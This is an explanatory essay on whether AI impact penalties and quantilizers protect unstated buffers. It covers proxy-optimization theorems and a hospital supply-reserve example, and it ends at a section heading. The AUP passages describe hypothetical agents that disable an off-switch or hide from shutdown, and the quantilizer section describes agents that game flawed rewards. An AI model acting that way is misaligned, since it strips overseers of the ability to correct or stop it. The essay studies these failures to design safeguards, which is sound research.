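# Can Impact Penalties Protect Slack That People Rely On but Never State?

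## What unstated slack is and why an optimizer uses it up

Slack is spare stock, time or capacity that usually sits idle but absorbs shocks. A buffer is one piece of slack, such as an extra week of food in a cupboard, an empty half hour between two appointments, or a spare bus that a transport company keeps in case another breaks down. On most days a buffer goes unused, and someone who looked only at those days would have trouble telling it from waste.

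People write down very little of the slack they depend on. A clinic's targets may cover waiting times and cost per patient but not mention the nurse who has no fixed duties on Tuesday afternoons, whom all the staff know to call when a colleague falls ill. Slack is unstated when people rely on it but don't include it in any objective, rule or constraint they give to the optimizer. Leaving it out matters more as software takes over purchasing, scheduling and dispatch, because a system that pursues a stated goal hard can usually find a use for idle resources. AI safety researchers have proposed general safeguards for things that nobody thought to list. The best known are impact penalties, which lower a system's reward in proportion to how much it changes the world. Whether they would protect unstated slack depends on how the slack disappears.

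Friedberg, in *Resilience and lean, just-in-time management*, traces "organizational slack" to Cyert and March's 1963 book *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm*. There it means reserves, often hidden, that let people inside a firm escape the constraints management imposes to align their work with the firm's objectives. This suggests that people may leave their slack unstated partly because they don't want those who set the targets to see it.

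A broader definition, common in online essays, is the absence of binding constraints on behaviour. *another look at slack* defends this definition and describes three ways a constraint can fail to bind: someone may remove it, a person may gain options for working around it, or a person may hold resources that buffer against it. Spare stock, time and capacity belong to the last case. The essay also explains that counting idle resources is a poor way to measure slack, because one tight constraint can limit everything else, and more of some other resource will not loosen it. (A hospital with a warehouse full of bandages has no slack against a shortage of blood.) Some writing, such as *Aligned AI Needs Slack*, uses the word differently, to mean loose constraints on an AI's own goal.

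### The vocabulary of decision processes

Researchers usually describe a system that pursues a goal over time in terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial which actions earn the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018) is the standard textbook. A *state* describes how things stand at a given moment, such as the stock on every shelf this morning. An *action* is something the system can do in a state, and it leads, perhaps with some randomness, to a new state. The *reward* is a number the system receives at each step. A *policy* is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

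Rewards arrive at different times, so the system weights them by delay before adding them up. The *discount factor*, γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A stream of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃, … is therefore worth r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …. With γ at 0.99 and one step a day, a reward that arrives 100 days after the first counts for about 37% of what it would if it arrived with the first. The *Q-value* of an action in a given state is the expected discounted total from taking that action now and following some policy afterwards, usually the best one. An optimizer here is a system that picks the action with the highest Q-value.

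These sums include only the reward. A shop that earns reward for profit has a reason to hold spare stock even if nobody mentions stock, because empty shelves lose sales, so the reward protects that buffer indirectly. Unstated slack is at risk when the harm from losing it also falls outside the reward, or comes so late that the discount factor shrinks it to nothing. In those cases, running the buffer down has the higher Q-value if it frees anything the reward counts.

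### Why unmentioned attributes fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) turned this observation into a theorem. In its model, a robot changes the world on behalf of a human who cares about L different attributes of the world. The human's true utility U rises with every attribute. Listing all L attributes is too hard, so the human gives the robot a proxy objective that mentions only J of them, with J smaller than L. The proxy rises with each attribute it mentions and does not depend on the unmentioned attributes.

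A constraint function C measures how much of the limited, shared resources a state uses, and only states with C at or below zero are feasible. Increasing any attribute raises C. Each attribute has a floor, the lowest value it can take. The robot starts from the current state and moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as it can go. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the path or the algorithm.

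By their Theorem 1, if this process settles at a final state, every unmentioned attribute is at its floor there. The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the process has settled at a state where some unmentioned attribute, say spare stock, is still above its floor. Lowering spare stock by a tiny amount leaves the proxy unchanged, because the proxy does not depend on it, but frees some resources, because every attribute takes resources to maintain. Those resources can go toward increasing an attribute that the proxy does mention, and since C is continuous, a small enough increase will fit within the constraint. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy score, so the process cannot have settled at the original one.

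The proof applies however small the gain, so the robot will give up the last unit of spare stock for an improvement too small for anyone to notice. It doesn't need bad intentions to do this. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) makes the same point about AI training in general, that optimizing an incomplete criterion can be enough to cause failure without any deliberate deception.

Two of the assumptions matter most when the attribute is slack. The first is that keeping the attribute takes resources that could go toward the stated goal. This is nearly always true of slack, since spare beds take up rooms and spare hours have to be paid for. The second is that an unmentioned attribute never helps a mentioned one. The shop with its spare stock violates this assumption, so the danger there is smaller than the theorem implies.

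Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four. Users have limited attention and the interface has limited space, so the squares of the four values can total at most 100. Ad revenue is easy to measure and community well-being is extremely hard to measure, and the designers include only ad revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with diversity and well-being both high.

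To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the two proxy attributes start at 1 each and the two unmentioned ones at 7 each, which uses exactly the 100 available (1 + 1 + 49 + 49). Suppose also that no attribute can fall below zero, and that the system shifts resources evenly from the unmentioned pair to the proxy pair.

| Stage | Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy score | True utility |
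|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Late | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The proxy score and true utility both rise during the first half of the run, and true utility reaches the highest value the constraint allows. After that, the proxy keeps rising while true utility falls. The tradeoff is worst in the last stretch, when the proxy gains 0.14 and the unmentioned attributes lose everything they had left. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plot the same rise and fall, and find that true utility ends below its starting value whichever two of the four attributes the designers put in the proxy.

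### How bad the end state has to be

An attribute at its floor need not be a disaster, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the final state in Theorem 1 may even be optimal. Their Theorem 2 identifies when it must be bad. The main condition is compactness, which means, roughly, that for any chosen level of utility, moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either worse than that level or beyond what the shared resources can support. This tends to hold when each additional unit of an attribute brings less benefit for the resources it takes.

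Theorem 2 adds that the loss from an incomplete objective has no limit, provided that the neglected attribute can fall far enough. Given compactness, for any utility level and any unmentioned attribute, optimizing the proxy ends with true utility at or below that level if the attribute's floor is low enough. This holds for every proxy that leaves something out and every optimization method that maximizes the proxy. Compactness is also necessary for this guarantee. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the loss disappears if the robot can hold every unmentioned attribute constant, and that a human who keeps revising the proxy can avoid the loss under further assumptions.

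*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026) attacks the proviso about the floor. Neth accepts Theorem 1 and reproduces its proof, but doubts that compactness explains why proxies fail. The main example has two goods, happiness x and beauty y, with true utility x + y. Neither can fall below zero, and limited resources require that 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best feasible state has about 3.32 of each, for a total near 6.64. Suppose beauty is hard to measure and the proxy counts happiness alone. Optimizing the proxy then pushes beauty to zero and happiness to about 4.25, so true utility is also about 4.25.

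Whether this counts as a failure depends on the starting point. A world that began with 3 of each had a utility of 6 and ends up worse off, while one that began with 2 of each had a utility of 4 and ends up slightly better off, even though the optimizer destroyed all its beauty. Compactness holds in both cases, but in the second, beauty could fall only 2 units before reaching its floor. Similarly, in the content example, if diversity and well-being had started at 5 each instead of 7, true utility would have risen from 12 to 14.14. Theorem 2 shows that harm would follow if floors were low, but it doesn't show whether they are low.

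Neth also objects that compactness excludes too much, because it fails for any utility function that has a lowest possible value. If nothing can be worse than −100, say, then every state is at least as good as −100, and compactness would require the whole set of states the cost rule allows to be bounded. That set is unbounded, since the cost rule lets attributes fall forever. Yet proxies can do damage even when there is a limit to how bad things get. Neth shows this by squeezing x + y into the range between 0 and 1 with an S-shaped curve that leaves the ranking of states unchanged. Compactness no longer holds, but optimizing the proxy still drives the world into the same corner. This objection matters for slack because losing a hospital ward or a power line is a grave harm of limited size.

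Neth offers two conditions in place of compactness. *Minimal Balance* holds when every best feasible state keeps at least one unmentioned attribute above its floor. With Theorem 1, it implies that optimizing the proxy never reaches a best state, though the result may still be better than the starting point. The stronger condition, *Actual Balance*, holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. With Theorem 1, it implies that optimizing the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than if the optimizer had done nothing. Neither condition requires utility to fall without limit, and Actual Balance requires only a ranking of states as better or worse.

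Actual Balance describes the slack that people rely on well, because the buffer exists now and no saving from eliminating it would make up for its absence. Spare stock that nobody will ever need fails the condition, and an optimizer that removes it helps its owner. The part of the original argument that still holds is therefore narrower than Theorem 2, but it suits buffers better. An optimizer that runs to completion will drive an unmentioned buffer to its floor, and this makes things worse than they were whenever no other gain can make up for the buffer being that low.

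These results all concern the long run. Neth stresses that they don't establish how fast the process moves, and that an optimizer may improve things for a good while before making them worse. The most practical remedy Neth discusses is to optimize until things start getting worse and then stop. Somebody has to notice when that happens, which Neth concedes is hard when true utility depends on things nobody can measure or when the effects are delayed.

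How far a system goes in using up slack also depends on its ability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies agents that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes, and gives conditions under which sufficiently capable agents end in catastrophe while random or simple behaviour stays safe. One of its examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. Serious damage there takes competence, because an agent that acted at random would hardly get a single code change accepted. This applies less fully to slack, because most buffers are in plain view and easy to use up. Even a simple purchasing program can find the fullest shelf.

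Including the buffer in the objective may not be enough to protect it. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) follows up Neth's remark that leaving attributes out is only one way to build a bad proxy. In its model, the agent's objective rises with every attribute people care about, as true utility does, but may trade them against one another at the wrong rates. Such an agent always moves to the Pareto frontier, the set of states in which no attribute can rise without another falling, and some of these states can be very bad. Assuming that the set of possible attribute values is bounded, Cross and colleagues prove that for any level of utility, some proxy of this kind forces the outcome to that level or below exactly when the frontier contains a point that bad. For example, a restaurant agent whose objective counts both meals served and customer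 satisfaction may still sacrifice satisfaction entirely to serve more meals. A reserve with too little weight in the objective could be lost in the same way. Cross and colleagues make clear that they prove only that such proxies exist, and they do not estimate how often training would produce one.

### The depot example

In a simple example, a hospital ward uses 30 units of an essential supply every day. The hospital's purchasing system orders them four days ahead, and a depot delivers them each morning. The ward also keeps 40 spare units on a shelf.

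One delivery in 1,000 fails. When that happens, the ward takes its 30 units from the reserve and carries on, and the purchasing system can refill the shelf within a day. Two failures in a row could exhaust the reserve, but the example ignores this because the chance is one in a million for any given pair of mornings. Without the reserve, a single failed delivery leaves the ward with nothing that morning, and the ward shuts for good because a refill would take a day.

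The purchasing system earns reward only for lowering storage cost. The daily 30 units are gone by evening and cost almost nothing to store, so almost all of the cost comes from the 40 that stay on the shelf week after week. Nobody told the system what those 40 are for. The reserve is therefore an unmentioned attribute with a floor of zero, and keeping it raises the cost that the system is rewarded for lowering. By the argument of Theorem 1, the system cuts the reserve to zero.

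The Q-values give the same result. Let c be the storage cost that an empty shelf saves each day. If the system empties the shelf today, it collects c today and every day after, for a discounted total of c/(1 − γ). If it waits until tomorrow, the savings start a day later and are worth γc/(1 − γ). Emptying the shelf today is therefore worth exactly c more, whatever the discount factor. A more patient system would not spare the reserve either. It gives more weight to the future, when the closure happens, but the reward does not include closure. A closed ward has nothing to store, so the system keeps saving c a day.

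Without the reserve, the hospital's ward stays open on any single day with probability 0.999. If failures on different days are independent, the probability that it stays open for 1,000 days is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, which leaves a 63% chance that it closes by then. Unlike the world with 2 units of beauty, the ward is not protected by the floor, because a late truck forces a closure when the shelf is empty. As long as the hospital values an open ward above any saving on storage, Actual Balance holds over that period.

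The risk builds slowly, from 3% after 30 days to 31% after a year, and it passes one half on day 693. A manager who reviewed the new arrangement at the end of the first month would have a 97% chance of finding a lower bill and a ward that ran just as before. Neth's advice to stop once things get worse doesn't help here, because the closure is the first visible sign that they have. Before the closure, the purchasing system could have put the 40 units back within a day.

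## The view that penalising change protects slack

The purchasing system in the depot example empties the shelf because its reward covers only storage cost. The hospital could add a rule about the reserve, but it would need another for spare beds, another for the nurse with no fixed duties, and so on for every buffer that anyone relies on. Supporters of impact penalties doubt that such a list can ever be complete. They propose penalising the system for change in general, so that it leaves alone whatever its task does not require it to change.

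*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with the example of a robot that has to move a box across a room. A vase of water is in the way, and if the robot is rewarded only for moving the box, it will probably knock the vase over. The designer can subtract reward for a broken vase, but the robot could also damage the walls or short out an electrical socket, and it may be impossible to identify and penalise every such disruption.

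Amodei and colleagues also expect side effects to be bad on average, because the present state of the world may already reflect what people want. This reasoning fits slack well, since somebody put the reserve on the shelf, and a system that does not know why could still treat its presence as a sign that it matters. Side effects are also similar across tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, for example, so one general penalty might serve many systems. The penalty would be meant to make an agent prefer less disruptive ways of doing its job, not to stop it from having any effect.

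Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, had a much more powerful system in mind. They give it the utility function

U = u − λR

where u is the goal, R measures impact and λ is the penalty strength (they write μ). The goal u has an upper limit and R has none, so the AI cannot justify ever larger impacts by ever larger gains. They would rather penalize only harmful impact, but they think nobody can define the harmful kinds in advance.

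One of their measures describes the world by millions or billions of unrelated facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the Shanghai stock exchange's closing numbers. R is then the largest difference that turning the AI on makes to the probability of any combination of these facts. Nobody has to pick facts that matter, because an AI could hardly gain great power without disturbing some of them. This reasoning is weaker for an AI that might empty a shelf, since a small local change could leave every fact unchanged. Another of their measures takes a large set of utility functions and checks that knowing whether the AI is on makes little expected difference to any of them. Later penalties are more like this second measure.

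In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) review the field and observe that low impact has been hard to define formally. Most work on the definition since 2017 has focused on what to compare the world with and how to measure the difference.

### Choosing the baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, separate these two parts. At every step the agent receives

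reward − λ · d(current state; baseline state)

where d is the measure of difference. They use a penalty instead of a strict ban because some tasks need irreversible actions. An agent that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and the reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty. An agent that has to cross a room gains only a little time by walking through a vase, so there the penalty can win.

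The simplest baseline is the starting state. This works when the agent is the only source of change. Otherwise it creates an incentive for *interference*, preventing changes unrelated to the agent's task. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. Once the customer eats the sushi, the starting state can't be restored, so the agent can lower its penalty by taking the dish off the belt.

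The *inaction baseline*, which is the state the world would be in now if the agent had done nothing from the beginning, removes this incentive. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent incurs no penalty for letting the customer eat it. But this baseline also creates an incentive for *offsetting*, in which the agent undoes its own work. Suppose the belt carries a vase that will break at the end, and the agent earns a reward for taking it off. The vase breaks in the baseline, so the agent incurs a penalty for as long as the vase stays intact. The agent does best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt.

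*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction baseline* to remove offsetting. This baseline is what would have happened if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing in place of its latest one. The agent is therefore penalised for rescuing the vase only once, when it rescues it. Afterwards the rescued vase is part of the baseline, so putting it back would not reduce the penalty.

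A comparison over a single step misses delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole a moment later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase as well. To catch such effects, the agent can use a rollout, in which it simulates doing nothing from both the current state and the baseline state, then compares the two futures. Turner and colleagues compare them at one later time, while Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later step k, with weight (1 − γ)γᵏ.

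Turner and colleagues point out that each baseline assumes something about how the environment came to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that people arranged the world before the agent arrived, as they do when they stock a shelf. The inaction baseline assumes that they set helpful processes going, such as a standing delivery. The stepwise baseline assumes that they keep rearranging things in response to what the agent does. All three assumptions are plausible for slack, but the baselines protect it differently. The starting-state baseline keeps penalising the agent for a missing reserve until the reserve comes back, whereas the stepwise baseline penalises the agent when it uses the reserve up and then treats the empty shelf as normal.

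Even "doing nothing" needs a definition. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing means a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash would have spilled it too. A purchasing system has a similar problem, since doing nothing might mean leaving the stock alone or placing no orders. Amodei and colleagues suggest replacing inaction as the baseline with a policy known to be safe, even if it performs less well.

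### Relative reachability

With a baseline in place, the penalty still needs a measure of difference. An obvious one is how hard it would be to get back to the baseline state. Krakovna and colleagues define the reachability of state y from state x as

Reach(x → y) = the highest expected value of γᴺ that any policy can achieve

where N is the number of steps it takes to get from x to y. It equals 1 if the agent is already at y and 0 if it can never get there. The simple measure is then 1 − Reach(current → baseline). Its weakness is that any irreversible action brings the maximum penalty of 1. After breaking one vase, the agent could break a hundred more at no further cost.

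Relative reachability looks at every state the agent could have reached from the baseline:

d = average over all states s of max(Reach(baseline → s) − Reach(current → s), 0)

A room with two vases, each either whole or broken, has four possible states. With a discount factor of 1, reachability is 1 for any state the agent can get to and 0 for any other. From the baseline, with both vases whole, the agent can reach all four states. If it breaks one vase, it can reach only two, and the penalty is 2/4. If it breaks both, it can reach only one, and the penalty rises to 3/4. The simple measure gives a penalty of 1 in both cases. Relative reachability therefore gives the agent a reason to spare the second vase even if its task requires breaking the first.

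How well relative reachability protects slack depends largely on the discount factor. With a factor of 1, it penalizes only changes that the agent can never reverse, so it doesn't protect most buffers, which can be refilled. With a factor below 1, it also penalizes delay, because a state three days away counts for less than one a day away. It therefore penalizes running down a reserve even if a new order would restore it.

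The formula also gives every state the same weight. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people care about reaching some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback. They also propose using a representative sample of states, because comparing all pairs is impractical outside very small worlds.

### Attainable utility preservation

Turner and colleagues measure the ability to pursue goals instead of the ability to reach states. In AUP, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary rewards. For each one, the agent learns Qᵢ(s, a), the Q-value of action a in state s under the best policy for auxiliary reward i. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the penalty adds up how much the action changes these values:

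Penalty(s, a) = Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

The units of a reward are arbitrary. Doubling an auxiliary reward doubles its Q-values without changing the best way to pursue it, so the raw penalty has no natural size. AUP therefore divides it by a scaling term, usually the agent's total ability to pursue the auxiliary goals if it does nothing:

Scale(s) = Σᵢ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

The agent then maximizes

R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ · Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

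where R is the reward for its actual task. Turner and colleagues say that λ loosely expresses how far the designer thinks R might be wrong.

Suppose there are three auxiliary goals, with made-up Q-values of 10, 10 and 20 if the agent does nothing, and 8, 11 and 20 if it acts. The penalty is 2 + 1 + 0 = 3 and the scale is 40, so with λ at 1 the action reduces the agent's reward by 0.075.

A third of that penalty comes from a goal that the agent became better able to pursue. Relative reachability would ignore such a gain, but Turner and colleagues count it so that people can still correct the agent. An agent in a factory, for example, might expect people to switch it off unless it does something. It couldn't pursue any goal once it was off, so hiding would leave it far better able to pursue almost every auxiliary goal. A penalty on losses alone wouldn't apply to hiding, whereas AUP would penalise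 it heavily. However, Krakovna and colleagues note that penalising gains can also get in the way of desirable changes. An agent may be penalised for building up a useful reserve just as it would be for using one up.

AUP needs rollouts too, because each Qᵢ is the value of an action if the agent starts pursuing goal i at the next step. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. The only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now is worth 250. Doing nothing now is still worth 249, because the best policy for staying on would disable the switch a step later. The penalty is therefore only 1. If the rollout continues doing nothing until the shutdown, the comparison is between an agent that is on and one that is off, and the penalty is 250.

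The same arithmetic can hide other losses that the agent could repair one step later, which may include using up a buffer that it can quickly refill.

Relative reachability is a special case of AUP that uses one auxiliary reward for each state, given for reaching that state, and counts only decreases. More generally, AUP lets the designer choose a handful of auxiliary goals instead of comparing every pair of states.

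### The future-tasks penalty

Relative reachability and AUP began as plausible formulas. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, derive a third from a reason for caring about side effects, which is that people may want the agent to do something else later in the same environment. A broken vase matters because somebody may want to put flowers in it. Their method pays the agent for staying able to do such tasks, so the penalty takes the form of a lost bonus:

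bonus(s) = β · D(s) · Σᵢ F(i) · Vᵢ(s)

Each future task i is to reach one goal state, and its probability F(i) is the same for every goal state. Vᵢ(s) is the expected value of γᴺ, where N is the number of steps the best policy takes to reach that goal from s. D(s) is 1 when the current task is over and 1 − γ before that, because the method uses 1 − γ as the chance that the current task ends at any given step. β is the weight on future tasks relative to the current one, much as λ is the weight on a penalty relative to the reward.

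On its own, this bonus encourages interference. Any future task that involves a plate of food becomes impossible once somebody eats it, so the agent has a reason to take the food away. Krakovna and colleagues solve this with an imaginary reference agent that has followed a baseline policy, such as doing nothing, from the beginning. The real agent earns the bonus for a task only when both agents have reached the goal. In a world without randomness, if the real agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs m, the value of the task becomes

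Vᵢ = min(γⁿ, γᵐ)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and a goal is three steps away for the reference agent and five for the real one. The full bonus would be 0.9³, or about 0.73, but the real agent gets 0.9⁵, or about 0.59. Relative reachability would penalise that state by exactly the difference, 0.14, so the two methods create the same incentives. If the real agent moves within two steps of the goal, it still gets only 0.73. If the reference agent can never reach the goal, neither agent gets a bonus for the task, so the real agent no longer has a reason to take the food. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a world without randomness, no policy earns a larger bonus than the baseline policy does.

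Randomness makes this harder. Krakovna and colleagues consider a person who walks into a room and has a 10% chance of knocking over a vase. The agent should not interfere when the person would knock it over, and should not break the vase itself in the other 90% of cases. This requires comparing the agent's world with a baseline in which chance events turn out the same way, and Krakovna and colleagues say it is unclear how to do this outside a simulator. This matters for slack because people keep buffers for chance events such as a late truck.

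The 2020 paper also argues against the stepwise baseline. In its example, an agent leaves a house to go to a store, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. With the stepwise baseline, the agent receives a penalty for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, because the rollout predicts the break. It receives this penalty even if it later closes the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase will break by default, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. With the inaction baseline, the agent compares its situation with one in which it never left and the vase is whole, so it has a reason to close the door.

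Closing the door is a useful kind of offsetting. To prevent the harmful kind, Krakovna and colleagues suggest rewarding the finished state instead of the act. An agent that earns reward for as long as the vase is off the belt has no reason to put it back on. Useful offsetting matters for buffers because an agent that borrows from a reserve should replace what it took. An inaction baseline encourages the agent to do this, but a stepwise baseline does not.

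### Why preserving many abilities might preserve the one nobody listed

None of these formulas includes a term for a hospital reserve. The argument that they would protect one anyway comes from Turner and colleagues, who propose that the abilities to pursue different goals tend to rise and fall together. Someone who goes hiking can't reach the airport as quickly. Spilling paint in a factory makes every goal that involves a clean floor harder to achieve, and breaking a machine does the same to every goal that involves the products it could have made. The designers' actual goal is likely to be among those affected. An agent that preserves its ability to pursue many goals would then tend to preserve its ability to pursue the designers' goal, even if that goal is missing from its auxiliary set.

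The argument treats reward design as a repeated process in which designers give the agent a reward, notice a mistake and correct it. The correction helps only if the agent hasn't already destroyed what the corrected reward needs. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, formalizes this as a game in which the agent learns the true objective only after a delay. The agent's best strategy is to maximize its expected performance across the objectives people might turn out to have. Turner presents AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact, but acknowledges that the thesis offers no reliable way to stop AI agents from seeking power.

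The main evidence for the correlation comes from auxiliary rewards that assign a random number to every state. If abilities were unrelated, a designer would have to generate an enormous number of these before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". Five were enough in the small grid environments that Turner and colleagues used. This supports the claim for worlds with only a few objects, where one crate stuck in a corner rules out a large share of possible states. But a hospital contains thousands of things that can change independently, and a random goal might depend very little on any one shelf.

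Turner and colleagues expect that agents that see only part of their surroundings would do better with a few auxiliary goals related to the task. They imagine training an agent to handle vases, then to clean, then to make products, and using what it has learned about those goals to measure the impact of its next job. The designer would need to know much less than if they had to list every buffer. Someone who has never heard of the ward's reserve could still think of "treat tomorrow's patients" as an auxiliary goal.

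The argument is strongest for slack that has many uses. Money, free hours and empty rooms help with almost any goal, so using them up should affect many auxiliary rewards. A stock of one medical supply helps with far fewer goals, so whether the penalty protects it depends more on which goals the designer includes.

### When a gain on the proxy is a real gain

The model in which optimization drives every unmentioned attribute to its floor also contains an argument in favour of impact penalties. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell ask what would happen if the robot could somehow leave all the unmentioned attributes alone. They write the state as two parts, the mentioned attributes s_J and the unmentioned attributes s_K, with s_K⁰ for the starting values of the unmentioned ones. The human then gives the robot this proxy:

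Proxy(s_J) = U(s_J, s_K⁰)

The proxy is the true utility of the mentioned attributes, calculated as if every other attribute kept its starting value. Proposition 2 shows by a single substitution that the proxy equals true utility in every state where the unmentioned attributes do keep their starting values. Among these states, any gain on the proxy is therefore an equal gain in true utility, and maximising the proxy does no harm.

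In one version of the content recommendation example, diversity and well-being start at 5 each, and revenue and engagement start at 1 each. A robot that is not allowed to change diversity or well-being can raise revenue and engagement to 5 each, which increases true utility from 12 to 20. A robot without the restriction ends with a true utility of 14.14.

The restriction can also block improvements. If diversity and well-being start at 7 each, they leave so little of the shared resource that combined revenue and engagement cannot increase. True utility stays at 16, below the maximum of 20, because reaching 20 requires giving up some diversity and well-being.

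Proposition 5 addresses this problem by combining the restriction with regular human input. In each round, the human picks the attribute that yields the most utility per unit of resource and the one that yields the least, and lets the robot trade one against the other while the rest stay fixed. In the last example, the human could first release revenue and diversity, which would both move to 5 and bring true utility to 18. Releasing engagement and well-being next would bring it to 20. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this process converges to a best feasible state if utility is concave and the constraint function is convex, which means roughly that each extra unit of an attribute adds less utility than the one before and uses at least as much of the resource. People could use this process to run down an oversized reserve deliberately, but they would need to know what each buffer is worth,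 and they seldom know that about slack they have never stated.

In practice, Proposition 2 requires the proxy to value the mentioned attributes correctly and the robot to keep the unmentioned ones exactly where they were. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell warn that the second requirement is fundamentally difficult to meet, because the set of unmentioned attributes is presumably large and nobody knows what is in it. Impact penalties are meant to avoid this problem by limiting change to the world as a whole, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that to remain hard to do robustly. A penalty also discourages change without ruling it out, so it comes close to the proposition's guarantee only when it is strong enough to keep the unmentioned attributes nearly constant.

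### What the view predicts for the depot

Supporters of impact penalties would expect the 40 spare units to stay on the shelf, even if the hospital never explained what they were for or forgot they existed. Emptying the shelf changes the ward from how the purchasing system found it, and also from a baseline in which the system keeps placing its ordinary orders. It makes well-stocked states harder to reach, and it makes any auxiliary goal that needs the supply harder to pursue when a delivery fails. In return, the system saves only a little on storage each day, so even a modest penalty should outweigh the benefit.

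This prediction holds only if the loss measured by the penalty exceeds the saving. That loss could be small, because the purchasing system can refill the shelf within a day and the truck arrives on 999 mornings out of 1,000.

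## The view that limiting optimization and planning for the worst is safer

An impact penalty changes the purchasing system's objective but doesn't limit how hard it searches for plans. Some researchers think the search itself is dangerous, because a system that compares every possible plan will find the one that empties the shelf, however strange that plan would seem to a human buyer. They propose that the system should stay close to behaviour people already trust, or judge each plan by how badly it could turn out.

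*Embedded Agency* (2019) explains the danger of strong optimization through Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once somebody aims for it. The law has several forms, which tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization, so a proxy that works under mild pressure can fail under strong pressure. In the essay's example, a random pick from a large heap of apples with only one rotten apple is very likely safe, but someone who searches as hard as possible using a flawed measure might end up choosing among only bad apples.

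### How a quantilizer works

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), turned this idea into a method called quantilization. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces it with the example of a system whose only goal is to make money on the stock market, even if that causes a crash. Human traders rarely do anything that could crash a market, so a system that chose from the better actions human traders take would rarely do so either.

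A quantilizer needs a base distribution, a trusted source of options such as the plans human buyers write. It ranks these options by their score on the stated goal and keeps the best ones until they make up a fraction q of the base distribution. It then picks one of them at random, in proportion to how often the base distribution produces it. When q is 1, the quantilizer imitates the base distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes an optimizer limited to options the base distribution could produce.

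Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee, which follows from one property of this procedure. Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. Options well inside the top fraction have Q(a) = D(a)/q, those below it have Q(a) = 0, and an option on the border falls in between. So for every option

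Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Now let cost(a) be any harm that option a does, as long as it is never negative. Then

expected cost of the quantilizer = Σ Q(a) · cost(a) ≤ Σ D(a) · cost(a) / q = (1/q) · expected cost of the base distribution

A quantilizer with q at 0.1 therefore does at most 10 times as much expected harm as the people it draws on, and one with q at 0.01 does at most 100 times as much. The proof makes no other assumption about the harm. The method is appealing for protecting unstated slack because nobody has to know that the reserve matters, as long as the trusted buyers rarely damage it.

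Taylor also proved that if all you know about the true cost is that the base policy keeps its expected value within some limit, no other method offers a better guarantee than quantilizing. *Explained Simply Quantilizers* treats this as the most important part of the work.

Carey shows that both results depend on which way the stated goal is wrong. He divides true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. Suppose the implicit reward averages at least −k over the human demonstrations and can never exceed c. The quantilizer's expected true performance is then at least

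expected explicit reward − k/q − c(1 − q)/q

With q at 0.1, the last term is 9c. It is needed because excellent plans in the other nine tenths of the demonstrations could make up for terrible ones in the top tenth, leaving an acceptable average. If the implicit reward has no upper or lower limit, only pure imitation has any guarantee. Slack is a favourable case because, if normal running with a full shelf counts as zero, a missing reserve can only lower the implicit reward, so c is zero and the last term disappears.

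Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. A car had to reach a finish line but earned reward for being far to the right, a robot had to hop forward but earned reward for leaning forward, and a pinball player could pile up points by trapping the ball between two bumpers. In all three, a trained optimizer earned a high explicit reward but did badly by the true measure, and the quantilizers did better. Only a quantilizer with q at 0.01 on the hopping task did substantially better than plain imitation, and in the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. Most of the safety seems to have come from the human demonstrations, not from how the quantilizer selected among them.

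### A quantilizer in the depot

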